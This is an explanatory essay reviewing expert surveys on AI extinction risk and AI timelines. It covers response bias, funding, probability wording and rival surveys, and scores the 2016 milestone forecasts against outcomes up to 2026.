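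The team's data show that she was right about who replied. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at only 69% of the base rate, and people who worked in industry were about 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But this probably had little effect on the result. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, raises the separate concern that the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

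More seriously, people who fear AI may have been more willing to answer. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and Grace argues that few recipients could have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction. But the invitation also linked to earlier surveys and named some of the researchers, so a curious recipient could have found out.

In 2023 about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 73% did in 2022, so this defence does not extend to the earlier survey. A further 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, the share of people at 5% or above would drop from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just under 5%. That assumption is extreme,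 but the calculation shows that the exact figure is less robust than the completion rate suggests.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, compared with 9% among respondents who had thought about it a lot. When researchers asked the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard a version of the general question, the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording and the date differed, but a sample made up mostly of worried people would probably have given answers closer to that audience's.

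This evidence makes the 5% median more representative of AI researchers' views but weaker as an expert judgment. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the median may depend little on respondents' knowledge of AI. Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

### Funding

AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, paid for the repeat surveys together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI were uncomfortable letting effective altruists set the agenda.

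Grace replies in the FAQ that the team has little reason to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it is paid to respondents to reduce bias. She writes that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to put it back. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the team skewed the results, but a weaker one to the complaint about the agenda, since a funder can influence which questions researchers ask without influencing the answers.

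### Does 5% mean 5%?

People who rarely work with small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". In a 2023 study of existential risks, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the ordinary way.

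Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers would do the same. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny chance. She also knows of no other study that has found the effect. If thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates so much, respondents who had thought most about the subject should have given lower numbers, but theirs were somewhat higher.

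The last argument is weaker than it looks, because worry may have led those people to think about the subject. The others are persuasive against a factor of a million, but less so against a factor of five or ten. In the same study, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). A future survey could test this directly by showing the example odds to a random half of the AI researchers.

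Grace lists the inconsistent answers as a serious limitation and says that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". Non-response bias is also hard to rule out, and she would like to pay some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differed. She defends the survey more modestly, saying its results disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

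### A survey that asked about worries

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The group argued that the AI Impacts survey had treated its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions about probabilities revealed little about how varied researchers' concerns were.

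The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since a separate 4% worried about aligning or controlling AI. For this reason Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story".

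The two surveys' results overlap more than the dispute suggests. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, putting it first among eleven scenarios. Disinformation was also among the top three harms that UCL respondents picked from a list. 87% of the UCL respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, which is consistent with the 68% in the AI Impacts survey who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

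Grace considers the UCL survey larger but weaker. She cites its 4% response rate, the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6% because they counted everyone who started the survey, whereas Grace counted only the 4,260 people in the final dataset. Her survey still has the higher response rate when both are counted the same way. About 18% of the people AI Impacts reached opened the survey and 14% finished it, while 7.6% started the UCL survey, which offered no payment, and 5% finished it.

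### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". They were still unpublished in March 2026, when the creator of the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) extended its deadline to wait for them. No results seem to have appeared since.

According to Grace, the team behind the 2024 survey gave people who did not want to take part a link for explaining why. Only twelve of the tens of thousands invited used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objected to its use in campaigns to slow AI down, and the other to the attention that long-term risks receive at the expense of present ones.

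## How the forecasts have fared, 2023 to 2026

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and her colleagues considered whether AI experts could foresee AI progress. They weighed the poor record of political experts, documented by Philip Tetlock, against the regularity of technical progress and the gains from averaging forecasts. They acknowledged that AI might be harder to predict than politics because it depends on scientific breakthroughs, but AI performance in game playing and computer vision had followed regular trends that experts could use. The surveyed experts expected many of the milestones within ten years, so events would provide evidence about "the reliability of individual experts".

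The ten-year forecast period ended in June 2026. Each respondent dated only four of the 32 milestones, so the results show little about any individual's accuracy. People who have scored the forecasts have instead used the group's median answers.

### Levermore's score

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Patrick Levermore (2023) compared the survey's milestone forecasts with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He used the medians from the fixed-probabilities framing. Because a milestone counted as feasible if a lab could reach it in under a year, he subtracted one year and used the chances respondents had given for 5.5 years. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine milestones in that time, and judged that ten had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to fifteen.

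A forecaster can get the total right and still be wrong about which milestones will happen, so he also calculated a Brier score. If p₁ is the probability given to the first milestone, and o₁ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

[(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p₃₂ − o₃₂)²] / 32

The experts' Brier score, the average squared error of their forecasts, was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% for every event would score 0.25. A 10% forecast has a squared error of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

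Levermore also scored altered versions of the forecasts. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 gave a score of 0.27, dividing by 1.5 gave 0.29, and shuffling the forecasts at random among the milestones gave 0.31. He concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job" and that readers should trust their remaining forecasts slightly more.

Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that were met (10 of 32), would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the experts. Nobody in 2016 could have known that share, so this comparison relies on hindsight about how many milestones would be met, but not about which ones.

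The experts knew something about the order in which AI would master the tasks. The 0.31 came from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, still clearly worse than 0.21. More than 70% of the experts' total penalty came from six milestones that had already happened but to which Levermore assigned a 10% chance.

Levermore produced some of those 10% figures by rounding down. Respondents gave Python coding a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, and he entered it as 10% at 5.5 years. He thought this treated the experts unfairly. Drawing straight lines between the stated points instead gives a score of about 0.22, so the rounding made little difference. This method improves the experts' score on coding but worsens it by as much on other tasks, most of all the video game Angry Birds, where it raises their forecast of success from 50%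 to 80% even though no machine had beaten the best players.

His verdicts on the milestones affected the score more. He first published a score of 0.19, but after reading comments he decided that beating the best StarCraft players was unmet and that explaining a machine's moves in a game was met. The whole increase came from the second change, because the StarCraft forecast stood at 50% and would score the same either way. Counting the high-school essay as met would have raised the score again, to 0.24. He also counted only public achievements, although the survey asked what a lab could do if it chose to, so he may have missed some milestones.

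### A second survey, a worse result

Scott Alexander graded the same medians in his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* and was at first impressed. By his count, the 2016 respondents had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Angry Birds was the only milestone that missed the date by which they had been 90% sure it would happen. The even split was partly an effect of when he was writing, because in 2023 a milestone predicted for 2026 could already count as early but could not yet count as late.

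The 2022 respondents' forecasts changed his mind. Of the milestones he graded, nine came sooner than the respondents expected and none came later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Some had already happened before the survey, which may have confused people. But ChatGPT met five others about three months after the survey, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

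Alexander suspected that people answer with a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If an event happens in 2023, someone who said "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 will look prescient for the first answer and foolish for the second. If respondents did only this, their dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. If they had learned nothing and kept their original dates, there would have been no shift. The median shift was three years, about half of what his explanation alone would predict, and it remains unclear how much of the 2016 panel's success was luck.

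### Milestones up to December 2026

The table gives ten milestones with the aggregate forecasts from the 2017 paper. Alexander's verdicts supply the outcomes up to 2023.

| Milestone | Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | 2019 | Unmet in June 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Unmet in June 2023 |
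| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 7.2 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 7.8 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 11.4 | 2027 | Number 58 by August 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 | 2050 | December 2025 |
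| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 43.4 | 2059 | By late 2026 |

The experts' largest errors were in mathematics. The start-up Axiom entered its theorem-proving system, AxiomProver, in the Putnam competition of 6 December 2025 and received the problems as each part of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all 12 problems with computer-checked proofs, eight of them within the exam time. It solved the other four over the following days, according to Axiom's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

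The extra days matter if the milestone is read strictly. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest, reports in *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* that the best student scored 110 out of 120. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, so AxiomProver would not have matched the best entrants under their time limit. But the survey question was what a well-resourced lab could build within a year, and by then only speed was left to improve, so the milestone was feasible about 24 years before its forecast date.

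The forecast for publishable theorems was even less accurate. Respondents had put the 50% date more than thirty years away, but by late 2026 AI systems had settled open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which is well above the standard of a good journal paper. The survey's wording also required the machine to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. People chose many of the problems, so on a strict reading the milestone could still be unmet.

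The 2022 panel that Alexander criticised was far more accurate about the Putnam milestone than the 2016 panel. It expected AI to reach the milestone in 2027, five years after the survey, and AI took a little over three years. A typical answer in 2016 had been 35 years.

The experts' forecasts for language and coding were one to four years too late. Alexander called their 2023 date for the essay exactly right, but that date is the median from the fixed-probabilities framing. The 2017 paper's abstract gives 2026, based on the average of both framings, which was about three years too late.

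The outcome for music is less clear. The rapper Fenix Flexin's song "Rubberz" had risen to number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, by early August 2026. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm…* (2026) describes how a producer showed that the music generator Treblo could easily reproduce the song's vocals. Treblo's detection tool rated the song "very likely Treblo". Catlin's *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer…* (2026) reported on 7 August that the rapper had admitted using AI after denying it for months. According to heise online's *Walk My Walk*, an AI song by the fictitious band Breaking Rust had topped a Billboard chart, but only the one for digital sales of country songs.

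Neither song met the milestone, which required the system to produce a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" as a complete audio file. A song could be good enough without charting, since songs can miss the Top 40 for reasons unrelated to quality. "Rubberz" also had help unrelated to its quality, from an established rapper's name and months of publicity over the dispute. The forecast date is late 2027, so the experts may still prove about right.

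The forecasts were too optimistic about at least one physical task, folding laundry. In June 2023, Alexander counted laundry, LEGO assembly and the 5 km race as unmet, though only the laundry date had passed. He described the laundry task as folding as well as "the best humans", whereas the survey required only the quality and speed of the median shop employee. Levermore had also judged it unmet a few months earlier, so the verdict doesn't depend on Alexander's error. The LEGO date fell in late 2024, and the race date falls in early 2028. Both milestones are demanding, since a robot must be able to build any LEGO set without specialised hardware, and a two-legged robot must outrun the fastest people through city streets.

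In 2023, Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The overall pattern is still close to that, but the largest forecasting error is now in mathematics, where progress has also been faster than expected.

### Which framing did better?

Ten years was one of the periods in the fixed-years questions, so those answers can now be tested in the same way. AI Impacts published medians that allow a direct comparison between the two groups for 24 of the 32 milestones. The fixed-years group gave a lower chance at ten years for 15 of them, the same chance for five and a higher chance for four.

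The next table covers the eight of these milestones that Levermore and Alexander both judged met, along with the Top 40 song.

| Milestone | Chance within ten years, fixed-probabilities framing | Chance within ten years, fixed-years framing | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Transcribe speech | 50% | 65% | Yes |
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 90% | 50% | Yes |
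| Write simple algorithms in Python | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Answer simple factual questions | 90% | 50% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 50% | 30% | Yes |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 50% | 27.5% | Not by chart position |

Over these nine events, the Brier score is 0.20 for the fixed-probabilities framing and 0.26 for the fixed-years framing. This is weak evidence that the fixed-probabilities framing is more accurate, because eight of the nine events happened and whichever group gave higher probabilities was bound to do well. The fixed-years group did much better on the song, the only event that didn't happen.

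Adding a single case, laundry, could change the result. The fixed-probabilities group gave it a 90% chance within ten years, and the fixed-years group gave it 55%. If no lab could have done it by June 2026, including it would bring both scores to 0.26. The cases are also not independent, since several came true together when ChatGPT appeared. Neither framing would have helped with mathematics. The fixed-years group gave the Putnam a 5% chance within ten years, and the fixed-probabilities group did not expect even a 10% chance for 15 years.

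### Where forecasters do well

These results fit the part of the original case for trusting experts that was about regular trends. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI researcher Miles Brundage (2018) gave his own predictions a Brier score of 0.22. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a field was "hot".

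The research group Epoch AI later found a similar result when it analysed 421 people's predictions about the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They were nearly as close on a test of machine learning research. They did worse on a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62% when the actual score was 82%, and far worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

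Those forecasts covered only about a year and mostly concerned tests with existing scores to extrapolate from. In 2016 nobody had a comparable series of AI scores on the Putnam, and respondents had to forecast decades ahead.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of their short-term forecasts. Accurate short-term forecasts are therefore limited evidence for the headline dates. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how much the tests matter.

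### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Forecasts would be easier to score if the same people answered every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public each month.

In the spring 2026 round, experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the round opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the round closed, a new model was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth that the experts expected by December had happened within three weeks.

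In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

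These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. For someone who gave the median expert's answers, the overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, around 2057.

The panel's AGI also differs from HLMI. It covers only non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as human labour, whereas HLMI must do every task more cheaply than people. Those differences should make AGI arrive sooner. But the system must also be commercially available and outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, and more than half of the panel must agree that it qualifies. HLMI has no such conditions. The panel's 2050 and the 2023 survey's 2047 for HLMI are therefore less comparable than they look, and the three-year gap is not evidence that experts have become more cautious.
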